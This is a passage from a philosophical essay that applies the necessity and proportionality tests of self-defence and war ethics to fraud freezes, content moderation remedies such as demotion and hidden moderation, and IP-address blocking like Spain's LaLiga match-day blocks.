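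The Red Cross tried to add such a reason. Its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), the result of six years of work with outside experts, deals mainly with when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. Section IX also limits the force soldiers may use against people who have lost that protection. The force must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. In the guidance's example, an unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and sends targeting information to an attacking air force by radio or mobile phone. He is a lawful target because he is taking a direct part in the fighting. But if the other side firmly controls the area and its soldiers can arrest him at no extra risk to themselves or anyone else, they should not kill him.

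Critics objected that the Red Cross had presented a new rule as an existing one. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the expert meetings, argued in 2010 that section IX had no basis in the law of war and brought police standards onto the battlefield. Boddens Hosang's objection about state practice, discussed earlier with the case of the sleeping fighter, is similar.

The dispute fits a wider division between military and humanitarian lawyers, which Luban (2013) describes in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*. Military lawyers start from the needs of war and treat legal limits as minor adjustments, while humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and treat war as a failure. Each group can find the other's reading of the same text outrageous, so more argument about the text may not bring them together. Luban himself thinks that military necessity,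 properly understood, already requires taking account of civilian interests, but that does not protect the man with the phone, who has given up a civilian's protection.

The Red Cross asks for little, since the fighter's life counts only when the options are otherwise equal. Even so, a platform that adopted this version of the war model would have to change some of its practices. If locking a dormant scam account until the holder proved their identity stopped the scam as surely as deleting it, and cost no more, the platform would have to lock it. Under the version Parks defends, it could delete the account without considering the alternative.

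### How much less effective may the milder measure be?

Milder measures rarely work exactly as well as harsher ones, so a usable standard has to cover those that work less well. Lazar develops one by starting with a simple definition and revising it whenever he finds a case where it fails. On the simple definition, a harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker.

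This considers only harm to the attacker. Suppose the defender can stop her by shooting her in the arm or the leg. The two wounds are equally bad for her, but a shot at the leg might also hit a passer-by. The shot at the leg is plainly unnecessary. Lazar therefore counts harm to anybody, but he gives the attacker's interests less weight than those of the defender or a bystander. He calls the result "morally weighted harm".

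Lazar next revises the standard to depend on what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would have concluded, and to compare risks of harm instead of actual harm. For example, a defender might shoot an attacker dead without knowing that a button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier. Given all the facts, the killing was unnecessary. But if necessity depended on all the facts, almost no killing would ever be necessary, because a perfectly placed shot could nearly always have disabled the attacker instead. Lazar thinks this would lead very quickly to pacifism. The evidence-based standard also seems right for the man with the broken van. The freeze was unnecessary if the company had good reason to think that a text message would settle the matter, not merely because he turned out to be honest.

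The hardest case is when the options differ in how likely they are to work. The defender has a 90% chance of surviving if he shoots the attacker dead, and a 50% chance if he disarms her and breaks one of her ribs. If he must choose the option that harms her least, he has to disarm her. But he would have to do so even if it had only a 10% chance of working, so this rule gives no weight to his survival.

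Lazar tries several repairs. The defender might consider only options with a sufficiently high chance of success, but any fixed cut-off would be arbitrary. He might instead be allowed to seek the best chance he can get without disproportionate harm, as long as he uses the mildest means of getting it. But he could then kill the attacker rather than disarm her and break her rib, just to raise his chance of success from 0.85 to 0.9. Under a third approach, in Article 57, a commander choosing between military objectives that offer a "similar" advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar replies that this just creates a new cut-off, at the point where two advantages stop being similar.

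Lazar concludes that no fixed order of priority will work and that the defender has to make a trade-off. On his final definition, a harm is necessary if, compared with every less harmful option, the extra protection it gives the people under threat justifies the extra morally weighted harm it risks. A reasonable person with the defender's evidence must be able to reach that judgement. In Lazar's example, one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while a second inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second is unnecessary, even though it gives more protection, because the five extra units of harm it inflicts avert only four more.

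Whether the defender may shoot therefore depends on how much the attacker's life counts. As a rough illustration, which is not Lazar's, suppose that shooting her is certain to kill her, and ignore the rib. Shooting adds 0.4 to the defender's chance of survival, so it meets the necessity condition only if her life counts less than 0.4 times as much as his. If disarming her had a 0.85 chance of working, her life would have to count less than a twentieth as much as his.

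Lazar also thinks that the less sure a defender is that the threat is unjustified, or that the target has lost any protection, the more the target's interests count and the harder it is to show that a harm is necessary. This is a problem for the ethics of war, because soldiers are usually much less sure of these things than someone fighting off a mugger. If they had to meet the mugging victim's standard, hardly any killing in war would be permissible. Lazar prefers to accept a looser standard for war. A payment company whose flags are right 8% of the time shares the soldier's uncertainty, but it can't make the same argument, because it could still fight fraud effectively under the stricter standard.

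### An account that may be stolen

Suppose a bank's software detects signs that a thief has taken over a customer's account, with £5,000 at stake. The probability of theft is p. The bank can freeze the account, which prevents 95% of the loss but costs an honest owner £400 in late fees and wasted time. Or it can demand an identity check, which prevents 85% of the loss and costs an honest owner £20.

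If there is a thief, freezing saves an extra 10% of £5,000, or £500. If there is none, freezing costs an extra £380. On Lazar's definition, freezing is therefore necessary only if

500p > 380(1 − p)

so p has to exceed 380/880, or about 0.43. Some people think that harming the innocent is worse than failing to prevent an equal loss. If harm to an honest owner counts double, the right-hand side becomes 760(1 − p), and p has to exceed 0.60. But if the bank treats everyone it flags as an enemy whose losses do not count, the right-hand side is zero and freezing passes at any p.

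The bank could also do nothing, which gives two more comparisons:

| How much an honest owner's losses count | The check beats doing nothing if p exceeds | Freezing beats doing nothing if p exceeds | Freezing beats the check if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the loss from theft | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Double | 0.009 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lazar judges proportionality by comparison with doing nothing, whereas necessity requires a comparison with every milder option. In the first row, a freeze at any probability between 0.08 and 0.43 is proportionate but unnecessary. About 8% of the flags in the ten-million-payment example were right, which puts them at the bottom of that range. At that probability, freezing the account instead of checking the owner's identity would prevent about £41 more in expected theft but do about £349 more in expected harm to honest owners.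 If a second, independent check had raised the probability to 89%, freezing would easily pass the necessity test, even with the honest owner's losses counted double.

A bank that had never built an identity check would have to choose between freezing an account and doing nothing, so it could freeze accounts at a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.43. Neglecting to build the milder tool would therefore give it more freedom to freeze accounts. The reasoning in *McCann* offers a way to prevent this, because it makes the bank responsible for its preparations as well as its final decision.

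The thresholds also depend on how much money is at risk and how well the identity check works. With £50,000 in the account and the other figures unchanged, freezing would be necessary at a probability of about 0.07. With the original balance and a better identity check that prevented 94% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 0.88. The calculation so far ignores the owner's inconvenience when there really is a thief, although that owner is innocent too and can't use a frozen account either. If both measures inconvenience her as much as they would any other owner, freezing is necessary only if 500p exceeds 380, so p must exceed 0.76.

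The bottom row of the table corresponds to the war model, but the bank could hardly justify using that row, because if it still needs to estimate p, it has not identified an enemy. Once it has identified a thief, p is close to 1 and freezing passes the test in every row.

### Label, demote, remove, suspend or ban

Content moderators have more than two measures to choose from. Goldman writes in *Content Moderation Remedies* that internet services have long been expected to remove rule-breaking posts or accounts as quickly as possible, and that many laws require them to. In *New Article* (2021), a summary of that article, he says he sorted dozens of options between leaving a post up and removing it, and that no single one is best.

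The main steps, roughly from mildest to harshest, are labeling a post with a warning or correction, demoting it so that fewer people see it, removing it, suspending the user from posting for a time, and banning the user permanently.

Which measure is necessary depends on how the harm happens. For a false claim about a vaccine, a label might be enough if most readers believe it. A label does not protect someone whose home address a stalker has just posted, so the platform has to remove the address. If the stalker keeps opening new threads with the address in them, each removal may come too late, and a suspension could be necessary. The woman with the bruised arm needed none of these measures. Even if her photograph had been graphic, a warning screen would have spared people who did not want to see it and left it available to her support group. Reddit similarly "quarantines" some whole communities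 behind a warning that users have to click through, and keeps them out of search and recommendations.

In a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the Beirut-based digital rights organisation SMEX (2026) proposed a police-like rule for harsher penalties. SMEX thinks Meta should suspend an account only as a last resort, where there is an actual risk of real-life harm, and never because a post is merely offensive.

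Penalties can also add up to a suspension without anyone having chosen one. On most platforms a removal puts a strike on the user's account, and enough strikes lead to suspension. Each removal might be necessary on its own even though the resulting suspension is not. Lazar describes a parallel case in self-defence, in which three people face three attackers. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing his own attacker, but together they could subdue all three without killing anyone. Lazar thinks that if they form a group that can act together, they do wrong as a group by killing, even if none of them does wrong individually. He applies this to armies, but a platform can coordinate its own departments at least as well as an army can, so it would have to consider whether the whole sequence of penalties is necessary, not only the latest one.

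### The case for demotion

Howard, who defended moderation as a form of rescue, argues in the UCL Uncovering Politics episode *Remove or Reduce?* that platforms should often demote harmful posts instead of removing them. The episode is about a paper in which he and the legal scholar Beatriz Kira assess moderation by the tests that human rights law applies to limits on speech, including necessity. When someone posts that climate change is natural, Howard thinks the legitimate aim of moderating the post is to keep public debate about the climate reasonably rational. A debate can survive some false claims as long as they do not take it over, so the platform only needs to limit how often people see them, not delete them.

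Another of his examples is posts that promote extreme fasting. He suggests that seeing one occasionally probably does little harm, but a vulnerable person whose feed is full of them may be in danger. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, supports his point about accumulation. Macdonald and Vaughan (2023) recount the coroner's findings in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*. Molly had begun looking at material on self-harm and suicide after becoming depressed, and platform algorithms then selected more of it for her. The coroner found that this material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. Some of it romanticised self-harm, though, and a platform might reasonably remove such posts altogether.

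Howard's argument does not apply to harms that a single viewing can cause. A death threat frightens its target the first time she reads it, and a post that gives the time and place of a planned attack can do harm if it reaches just one person willing to take part.

Howard's argument about necessity also depends heavily on how the platform describes its aim. He is right that demotion is almost by definition necessary to reduce a post's visibility, but lower visibility is only a means. If the aim is to prevent eating disorders, whether demotion does enough is a question of fact. Howard accepts that his examples rest on conjectures about the effects of speech and that social scientists have to test those conjectures.

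The interviewer, the philosopher Emily McTernan, put a dilemma to Howard. If people can still find a demoted post, it can still do harm. If they can't, the platform has in effect removed it, like a state that lets an author publish a book but keeps the few copies in a bunker. Howard replied that demotion comes in degrees. A platform can move a post down the feed, recommend it only to the author's followers, drop it from recommendations or hide it from search. This answers the dilemma fairly well. It also suits Lazar's test, since a platform can compare each degree with the next. But it means that saying a post was only demoted is a weak defence unless the platform also says by how much.

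Strong demotion can be a serious loss. Macdonald and Vaughan cite research on the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown. The protests dominated discussion on Twitter, which did not yet filter its feed by algorithm, while Facebook's algorithm was filling people's feeds with videos of the ice bucket challenge. Facebook had not judged the protests harmful, so this was not demotion in Howard's sense, but it suggests how much reach can matter to people who are free to post.

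### How well does demotion work?

YouTube has published one of the few figures on the effect of demoting borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. According to Macdonald and Vaughan, the company said in 2021 that the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70% since the demotions began.

This is a large fall, but the figure comes from the company itself and covers only the views that YouTube had set out to reduce, not those from subscribers or from links on other sites. Watch time is also not the same as harm. A 70% cut could prevent most of the harm if it comes from seeing many such videos, because fewer viewers would reach a dangerous amount. The cut might prevent very little if the harm comes from a few determined people who would search for the videos anyway.

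Independent evidence is scarce. Macdonald and Vaughan found that companies' transparency reports focus on posts that break the rules, and often cover nothing else, so outsiders can't tell how much borderline material a platform demotes or which measures it uses most. They also report that independent researchers have had little access to platform data. Anyone repeating the bank account calculation for a demoted post would have no good figures to replace the 95% and the 85%.

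Without those figures, the policing and war models lead to different defaults. An officer has to try the milder measure first unless there is reason to think it will fail, so a platform following the policing model would demote borderline posts first and remove them only if demotion proved inadequate. Macdonald and Vaughan similarly would have companies show an empirical basis for thinking a measure necessary and consider whether a less intrusive one would achieve the same aim.

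### Penalties that nobody notices

Users generally find out when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, points out that users often cannot detect demotion or removal from search results. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how many platforms quietly began to limit the reach of posts they considered not quite bad enough to remove. Users call this shadowbanning, although they disagree about what the word covers.

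The philosopher Étienne Brown prefers the term "hidden moderation". He defines it as limiting the spread of a post, without notifying the author, because the platform considers the post undesirable or close to breaking the rules (*The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation*, Blog of the APA, 2025). The term doesn't cover a post that spreads poorly because an algorithm predicts that it will bore people. Someone who doesn't know about a penalty can't change her behaviour to avoid the next one or point out a mistake.

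Judging which measure is milder requires considering how long a wrongful penalty would last. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends a small bakery's account, and the owner notices, complains and gets it back after three days. She loses three days of customers. If the platform instead demotes her posts, halving their reach without telling her, and nobody corrects the mistake for 60 days, she loses the equivalent of 30 days of customers. The measure that looked milder has done ten times the harm. A platform that defends demotion as the milder measure therefore has to count the errors that people would have caught if they had known about them.

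Brown's main argument is that citizens have a duty to help make their institutions fair, and that platforms wrong them by making this harder. If people outside a company can't see whose reach it has reduced, they can't tell whether it treats conservatives, pro-Palestinian activists or anyone else worse than others. Brown thinks this secrecy also encourages unfounded accusations of bias, since no public record could settle them. He bases his case on this duty rather than on the wrong to individual users because some philosophers doubt that people have a general right to an explanation.

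Platforms could fix much of this with little effort. Brown notes that moderation staff can typically already see the history of measures against a post, so the company could show the same history to its author. Howard suggests that authors should at least be able to check in their settings whether the platform has demoted a particular post. Some companies have told him that publishing the general policy is enough, but he doubts anyone would accept this answer for removals.

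Brown allows some exceptions. If a 40-year-old keeps sending friend requests to 14-year-olds, a platform that restricts his account should probably not tell him, because he might open another one. Police officers, similarly, need not give a warning that would put somebody in danger. That exception covers the man with the friend requests, but it is hard to see how it could cover the bakery.

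## Proportionality: how much harm to bystanders is allowed

Even the mildest measure that works can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose the shop can stop the infected laptop only by cutting off the whole hall of residence, because the virus would get past a challenge. The block is necessary, but the shop still has to decide whether stopping the attack is worth shutting out 399 other students. The answer depends on whose losses the shop counts and how much weight it gives each of them.

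### Harm to the target and harm to everyone else

McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable, from wide proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are not. Killing a pickpocket to save a wallet is disproportionate in the narrow sense, even if it hurts nobody else. Firing at an armed robber in a crowded shop might be fair to the robber but disproportionate in the wide sense.

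The division depends on liability, regardless of whom the defender targeted. McMahan does not apply it to payments, but the man with the broken van is a useful case. The payment company aimed the freeze at him, yet he had done nothing to become liable, so his lost weekend belongs in the wide assessment along with any harm to bystanders. Fraud systems can do most of their harm to people like him, as the example of the ten million payments showed.

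Only the policing model weighs harm to the target as well as harm to bystanders. The war model's test for bystanders comes from Article 51 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates.

The article lists civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. A day without internet access is none of these, so an operator that copied the rule word for word could ignore that loss. To be useful for software, a war model would have to add lesser losses to the list.

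### Four hundred subscribers

Suppose an attacker shares an internet address with 400 other subscribers. Blocking the address for a day saves a shop $2,000 in expected losses but costs each of the other subscribers $3 in wasted time and postponed purchases, or $1,200 in all.

If the subscribers' losses count the same as the shop's, the block passes, because $1,200 is less than $2,000. It fails once their losses are weighted more than about 1.67 times as heavily; at double weight, for example, they come to $2,400. Under the war test, the block passes unless $1,200 is excessive in relation to $2,000, and few people would say it is. Since "excessive" suggests a clear imbalance, the block might pass even if it cost the subscribers somewhat more than it saved the shop.

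Equal weighting is easiest to defend when the people harmed by the block also benefit from it. If the attacker is targeting the subscribers' own accounts at the shop, the subscribers might reasonably accept an occasional day's interruption. Equal weighting is harder to defend when the shop is protecting only its own revenue.

The usual reason for giving bystander harm extra weight is that doing harm seems worse than failing to prevent it. If the shop does nothing, the thief causes the $2,000 loss, but if it blocks the address, the shop itself causes the $1,200 loss. Fairness may justify more weight when the shop can spread its losses over thousands of sales and the subscribers get nothing in return for theirs. Neither reason shows that the weight should be two rather than one and a half, and using one and a half here would reverse the result.

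One defence of the looser war test is that commanders cannot make precise calculations under fire, but this hardly applies to a shop that knows its losses to the dollar.

Under all these weightings, 400 losses of $3 are as bad as one loss of $1,200. Some philosophers deny that small losses to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. On their view, if a single shop owner would lose the whole $2,000, no subscriber has a complaint nearly as serious, and the block would be proportionate even if harm to bystanders counted a hundred times as much. But if the thief would instead take $2 from each of 1,000 customers, each subscriber would lose $3 and so have a stronger complaint than any customer.

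An average can also hide a serious loss. Perhaps 399 subscribers lose $1 each and the last one, who misses an online job interview, loses $801. The total is still $1,200, but it is much harder to call that person's loss trivial.

The length of the block matters too, because subscribers remain without access after the attacker has moved elsewhere. If the attacker would have done all the damage in the first six hours, the remaining eighteen hours cost subscribers $900 and prevent no damage. A six-hour block would cost them only $300, which passes even at double weight.

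### How many people share an address

Many internet providers put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one address, usually without the customers knowing. They do this because IPv4, the older and still widespread version of the internet's addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unassigned addresses by the early 2010s.

*One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) describes how Cloudflare built software to recognise IP addresses that many people share. The researchers collected more than 200,000 addresses that providers shared among customers, 180,000 that belonged to VPNs and proxies, and nearly 900,000 that did not serve large groups. They found some of the shared addresses by tracing the route from more than 9,000 test devices to the internet, and others from labels that network operators had given their own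 addresses. They then trained a classifier on the traffic from each kind, and it was right 98% of the time. The most useful sign of sharing was variety in the traffic, since hundreds of people use more kinds of device and visit more unrelated sites than one household does.

Traffic from the shared addresses was no more suspicious than other traffic. On average, Cloudflare's software rated 7% of requests from a shared address as automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses, and the medians were almost identical. Yet the websites that use Cloudflare imposed rate limits on shared addresses three times as often. A rate limit caps how many requests an address may send in a given time, so 400 people sharing an address can exceed a cap meant for one person just by browsing normally.

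A rate limit is one of the milder restrictions, and Giotsas and Fayed did not measure how much it harmed the people affected. But they show that the rule a website chooses can harm bystanders even when the bot-detection software works well. Cloudflare says it is using the classifier to adjust its own products. An operator that can recognise a shared address has less excuse for treating everyone who uses it as one person.

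Giotsas and Fayed worried that the burden falls mainly on poorer countries, because large parts of Africa and South Asia have many users for each address. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, including Fayed, later cast doubt on part of that explanation in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (2026). They examined Cloudflare traffic from 198 countries and found no obvious pattern that predicts where traffic is most concentrated. They suggest that the supposed link with a historical shortage of addresses may be a misconception. An operator that wants to know whether its blocks fall unfairly on poorer users would have to measure it.

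A small share of IP addresses clearly accounts for much of the traffic. Habib and colleagues found that 5% of users' addresses sent 55% of the requests. Richter (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, found that massively shared addresses make up less than 2% of those in use but carry more than 40% of traffic, and that this share is growing. Blocking a busy address is therefore increasingly likely to affect many people.

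### Spain's match-day blocks

Websites share IP addresses as well. According to Habib and colleagues, fewer than 0.2% of the domains ending in .com, .net or .org have an address to themselves, and some addresses serve millions of domains. In 2022, Austrian internet providers obeyed an order to block several Cloudflare addresses, and the providers' customers lost access to thousands of unrelated websites.

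Spain has done the same thing repeatedly. In December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona ordered internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate football streams during matches, at the request of LaLiga, the Spanish football league, and the television arm of the telecoms company Telefónica. The blocks began in February 2025, and Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reports that the automatic blocking resumed with the new season in 2026.

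The main evidence on the side effects is *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, which covers January to June 2026. It comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that collects connection tests from volunteers. OONI counted an IP address as blocked in a given hour if more than 90% of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network failed while attempts from Frankfurt almost always succeeded. It then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

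About 554,500 of those domains, or 6%, were on a blocked address at some point. On several networks, blocking only 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains at once during most match times. The affected domains included the sites of several Amnesty International chapters, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo. The number of blocked addresses is a poor measure of the harm, because a single address belonging to the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592 domains, while 4,286 Amazon addresses accounted for only 11,647.

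The number of domains is an imperfect measure too. Perhaps hardly anyone in Spain wanted to visit the Bergamo court's website during a match, and OONI did not measure lost visits or lost income. For matches before 4 May, it also had to infer from later scans which domains were on a blocked address. Still, OONI thinks the true number of affected domains is higher, because its tests were strict and missed any address that no volunteer had checked. Cloudflare, whose addresses served about nine in ten of the affected domains, sponsored part of the research. Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that LaLiga has questioned the method and denies that its blocks are indiscriminate.

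Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, reports that the blocks left a consultant without access to their own company for 115 hours.

The benefit is even harder to estimate. LaLiga says piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year, but this is its own estimate of the total loss. The blocks may prevent only part of it, since pirates can move to new addresses and viewers can use a VPN. If the blocks save a tenth of the lower figure, or €60 million, over a 38-round season, that is about €1.6 million a round, or about €4 for each of 400,000 blocked domains. With equal weighting, the blocks pass if the average site and its visitors together lose less than €4 per round. If bystander harm counts double, the limit is €2. Nobody seems to have the figures to determine whether the blocks pass.

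Under the policing model, the league would have to pass this calculation and also keep harm to bystanders as low as possible. A 2023 discussion paper from the European Union's intellectual property office recommended limiting such blocks to the live event and sparing addresses known to host many sites. Most Spanish providers block only during matches, according to OONI, but the blocks include shared addresses.

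LaLiga's side can reasonably reply to the second recommendation that pirates would move to shared addresses if providers never blocked them, much as fighters might set up in a block of flats if no one were ever allowed to attack one. Under the law of war, the presence of civilians does not by itself protect a military target. But the attacker still has to count the people in the flats, and a league cannot make the equivalent count when an order lets it block an address without finding out who else is using it.

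The courts have so far left the blocks in place. In March 2025 the Barcelona court refused requests by Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, to annul its order. On 27 November 2026 Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it lacked "special constitutional significance". Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026) confirms the refusal, relying on LaLiga's press release. Van der Sar cites Spanish news sites as saying that the court also turned down Cloudflare's appeal. The Constitutional Court did not decide whether the blocks were lawful or proportionate.

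RootedCON has said it may still be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights. That court ruled against Russia in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), after the authorities blocked an IP address, which also cut off an innocent website that shared it.

### Which harms and benefits count

The calculations so far have counted every loss to the subscribers, however small, but only one benefit, the loss averted. Both choices are open to dispute. In *Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory* (2023), Fredrik Hjorthen and James Pattison defend what they call the Permissive View, which holds that every foreseeable effect of a cyber operation counts, even if it seems trivial, though some effects count more than others. For instance, harm that the defender does directly to innocent people counts more than harm the defender merely fails to prevent. It also matters whether the benefits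 go to people with a fair claim to them.

They illustrate it with the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline whose operator paid hackers a ransom of $4.4 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. An FBI task force later seized about $2.3 million of it. On the Permissive View, the FBI could count the experience its agents gained and the encouragement the operation gave other victims to come forward, as well as the recovered money.

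The philosopher Thomas Hurka counts all the harms of a war, including economic ones, but only the benefits connected with its just aims. On his view, if a war happened to end a recession, the recovery could not help to justify it, because merely economic gains cannot justify killing. Christopher Eberle limits both harms and benefits, counting only benefits that people have a right to and only harms that wrong somebody.

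These views can lead to different verdicts on the shared address, although none of these philosophers discusses such a case. Suppose the company that runs the shop's filter learns something from the attack that brings it $500 in later sales. If bystander harm counts double, the block does $2,400 of weighted harm. On the Permissive View, the block is proportionate because it brings $2,500 of benefit, if the company's gain gets full weight. On Hurka's view, the $500 does not count, so the benefit is only $2,000 and the block is disproportionate.

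On Eberle's view, much depends on whether the subscribers have a right to use the shop's website. If they don't, none of the $1,200 counts against the block, and it easily passes the proportionality test. The Spanish case differs because customers pay their internet provider to connect them to the sites it blocks.

Hjorthen and Pattison argue convincingly, against Eberle, that the grief of a guilty attacker's family is relevant to proportionality. They imagine two equally effective ways to kill the attacker, one of which would disfigure her and cause her family more anguish. Surely the defender should choose the other. If the family's grief is a reason to choose one measure over the other, it must have some weight, and it would be odd if it had none when the defender compares either measure with doing nothing. The same reasoning supports counting the subscribers' $3, whether or not they have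 a right to it.

They argue, against Hurka, that one cannot know whether an operation does economic harm overall without counting its economic benefits too. Economic gains also improve people's lives, for example by giving them more time with their families. Hurka's own argument is much weaker here because it relies on the seriousness of killing. It would be shocking to kill someone to end a recession, but much less so to inconvenience someone for an hour to improve a security product.

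The danger is that anyone who can count every benefit will be able to justify almost anything. Hjorthen and Pattison accept this as a practical problem, but reply that the Permissive View describes what matters in principle. In practice, they say, states make mistakes and abuse their principles, so only serious attacks should count as grounds for an offensive response. They are also open to limiting which effects decision-makers may count, but think this is probably unnecessary.

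For enforcement systems, such a limit looks more useful than they suggest. An operator knows its own gains in detail and may never hear from the people it shut out. LaLiga has warned that pirate streams expose viewers to malware and data theft. If it could count protecting those viewers as a further benefit of its blocks, it would have an incentive to estimate that benefit generously. An operator would be less likely to fool itself if it counted all the harms but only the benefits of stopping the threat it set out to stop. Hurka's rule could therefore serve as a safeguard against bias, even if he is wrong about what matters in principle.

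### Choosing which mistakes to make

A provider that blocks a shared address can know that it will cut off innocent people. A platform that uses software to remove posts knows that some removals will be mistakes, but not which ones. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that platforms should treat these mistakes as a choice. Any rule enforced on billions of posts will produce both false positives and false negatives, so platforms have to decide what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error they prefer.

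Douek contrasts this with an approach she calls "posts-as-trumps", which grew out of American free speech law and focuses on the speaker's interest in the individual post. She argues that large platforms have mostly moved away from it. They now weigh speech against interests such as safety and privacy, and write their rules knowing that they will enforce them imperfectly. She calls this systemic balancing and thinks it obliges platforms to be much more open about their reasoning and error rates.

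Her opening example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks, announced in March 2020 to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later, Facebook's software was hampering volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff, while scammers' advertisements were still getting through. Stricter enforcement would probably have caught more scammers and more volunteers. Facebook relaxed the ban in June. Platforms accepted more errors than usual during the pandemic because they judged that moderating badly would do less harm than not moderating at all.

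Douek is surely right that errors are unavoidable. A platform that insisted on certainty before every removal would leave many death threats online. But a platform can strike a good balance across the whole system and still treat some people unacceptably.

One reason is that a good average can hide a bad part. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts. Its software rated 900 of them almost certain to break the rules, and 891 did. It rated the other 100 unlikely to break them, and only 20 did. Overall, about 91% of the removals were correct, which is close to what Meta reports for Facebook. If a wrongful removal does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the system as a whole easily passes a proportionality test. But removing those 100 posts wronged 80 innocent people to catch 20 offenders, and the platform could have left them all up without affecting the other 900. The 80 people have a strong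 complaint, and the high average doesn't justify removing their posts, so the platform should have tested the 100 unlikely cases separately.

The remaining nine people wrote innocent posts that looked almost certain to break the rules. The platform could not have let their posts through without also letting through many that did break the rules. One could argue that it has not wronged these people, because they would have accepted beforehand a system in which everyone runs a small risk of losing a post in exchange for protection from threats and fraud.

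This argument works when the people who run the risk also get the protection and the risk is spread fairly evenly. It fails for someone whose posts the software misreads every month because of an unusual dialect, and for a Spaniard who has no interest in football but can't open Amnesty's website on a Saturday evening.

Even where it works, it may show only that the operator was allowed to act. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. The hiker is justified, but most people think he owes the owner for the furniture. If McMahan is right that looking dangerous does not make anyone liable, an innocent person whom a system harms by mistake is like the cabin's owner. The operator may have been right to use the system and still owe that person something. The platform would have to restore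 the post and cancel any strike, and the payment company might have to pay for the days without a van.

Paying such debts would also change which systems were worth running. For the merchant that loses $100 on each fraud and $20 on each honest sale it refuses, the best threshold was about 17%. If the merchant also had to pay $80 to every honest customer it refused, either kind of mistake would cost it $100, and the threshold would rise to 50%. But a customer can claim the $80 only if she finds out that the merchant refused her by mistake and can prove it.

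## Authority, notice and appeal

A customer who wants her $80 has to prove the mistake. If the merchant judges the claim itself, it saves $80 by deciding that it made no mistake. Someone the police wrongly arrested is better placed, because she can ask a court to rule on what the officer did.

### A common judge

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke distinguished people who share a judge with authority to settle their disputes from people who don't. Suppose two farmers claim the same cow. Without such a judge, each has to rely on his own opinion of who is right and on his own strength. Neither can safely give up the cow while they argue, because he may never get it back. If they share a judge, a farmer who gives up the cow tonight can still recover it next month if the judge rules for him.

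Police work depends on a judge with authority over both the officer and the suspect. A suspect who goes quietly does not admit guilt, and he can contest the arrest later under a law that also binds the officer. It is therefore fair to expect even an innocent man to submit to arrest. An armed defender cannot fairly expect the same of the person he is aiming at, because even if he is right about the threat, he has only his own judgment to support him.

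A bank and its customer are also subject to the same courts, which can hear a dispute between them. Some network attackers are beyond any court's reach, but the man with the broken van is not. A payment company therefore can't justify treating him as an enemy on the ground that nobody could settle their dispute afterwards.

Hardly anyone will sue over a deleted photograph or a weekend without access, so for most users the platform writes the rule, looks for breaches, imposes the penalty and hears the complaint. González Mama, Zara and colleagues point out in *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions* that states divide these powers among separate institutions that check one another, while platforms make rules and judge cases without such separation.

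An operator that is only defending somebody may not need authority, just as anyone may pull a bully off a child. But a platform that bans a user for posting nudity claims a right to make rules for other people and to decide whether they have broken them, and it needs some basis for that right.

### Ownership and contract

The usual answer is that the platform belongs to the company. Kashyap and Formosa (2023), in *The Authority to Moderate*, set out the strongest version of this argument before criticising it. They start with the philosophers Cohen and Cohen, who hold that owners may exclude people from their property. If a white supremacist walks into your house to lecture you on race, you do him no wrong by telling him to leave. Cohen and Cohen think a platform may delete a post or ban a user for the same reason.

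A right to exclude does not obviously cover demotion, which keeps users on the platform but makes their posts less visible. Kashyap and Formosa therefore appeal to two other rights of ownership. Owners may use their property to earn income, and platforms earn theirs by showing people posts that keep them watching. Owners may also decide what their property is for, which the legal scholar Larissa Katz calls agenda-setting authority. Together these rights would let a company remove, demote or promote whatever it likes and write its terms of service to match, leaving users who object free to go elsewhere.

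But ownership has limits. Owning a kitchen knife, for example, does not entitle you to stab anyone with it. Kashyap and Formosa argue that a platform's authority to moderate comes into question when its practices substantially harm users or society, or when it interferes with speech arbitrarily, by unreasonably treating similar posts differently or different posts alike. In either case, they hold, there is a presumption that the state may step in.

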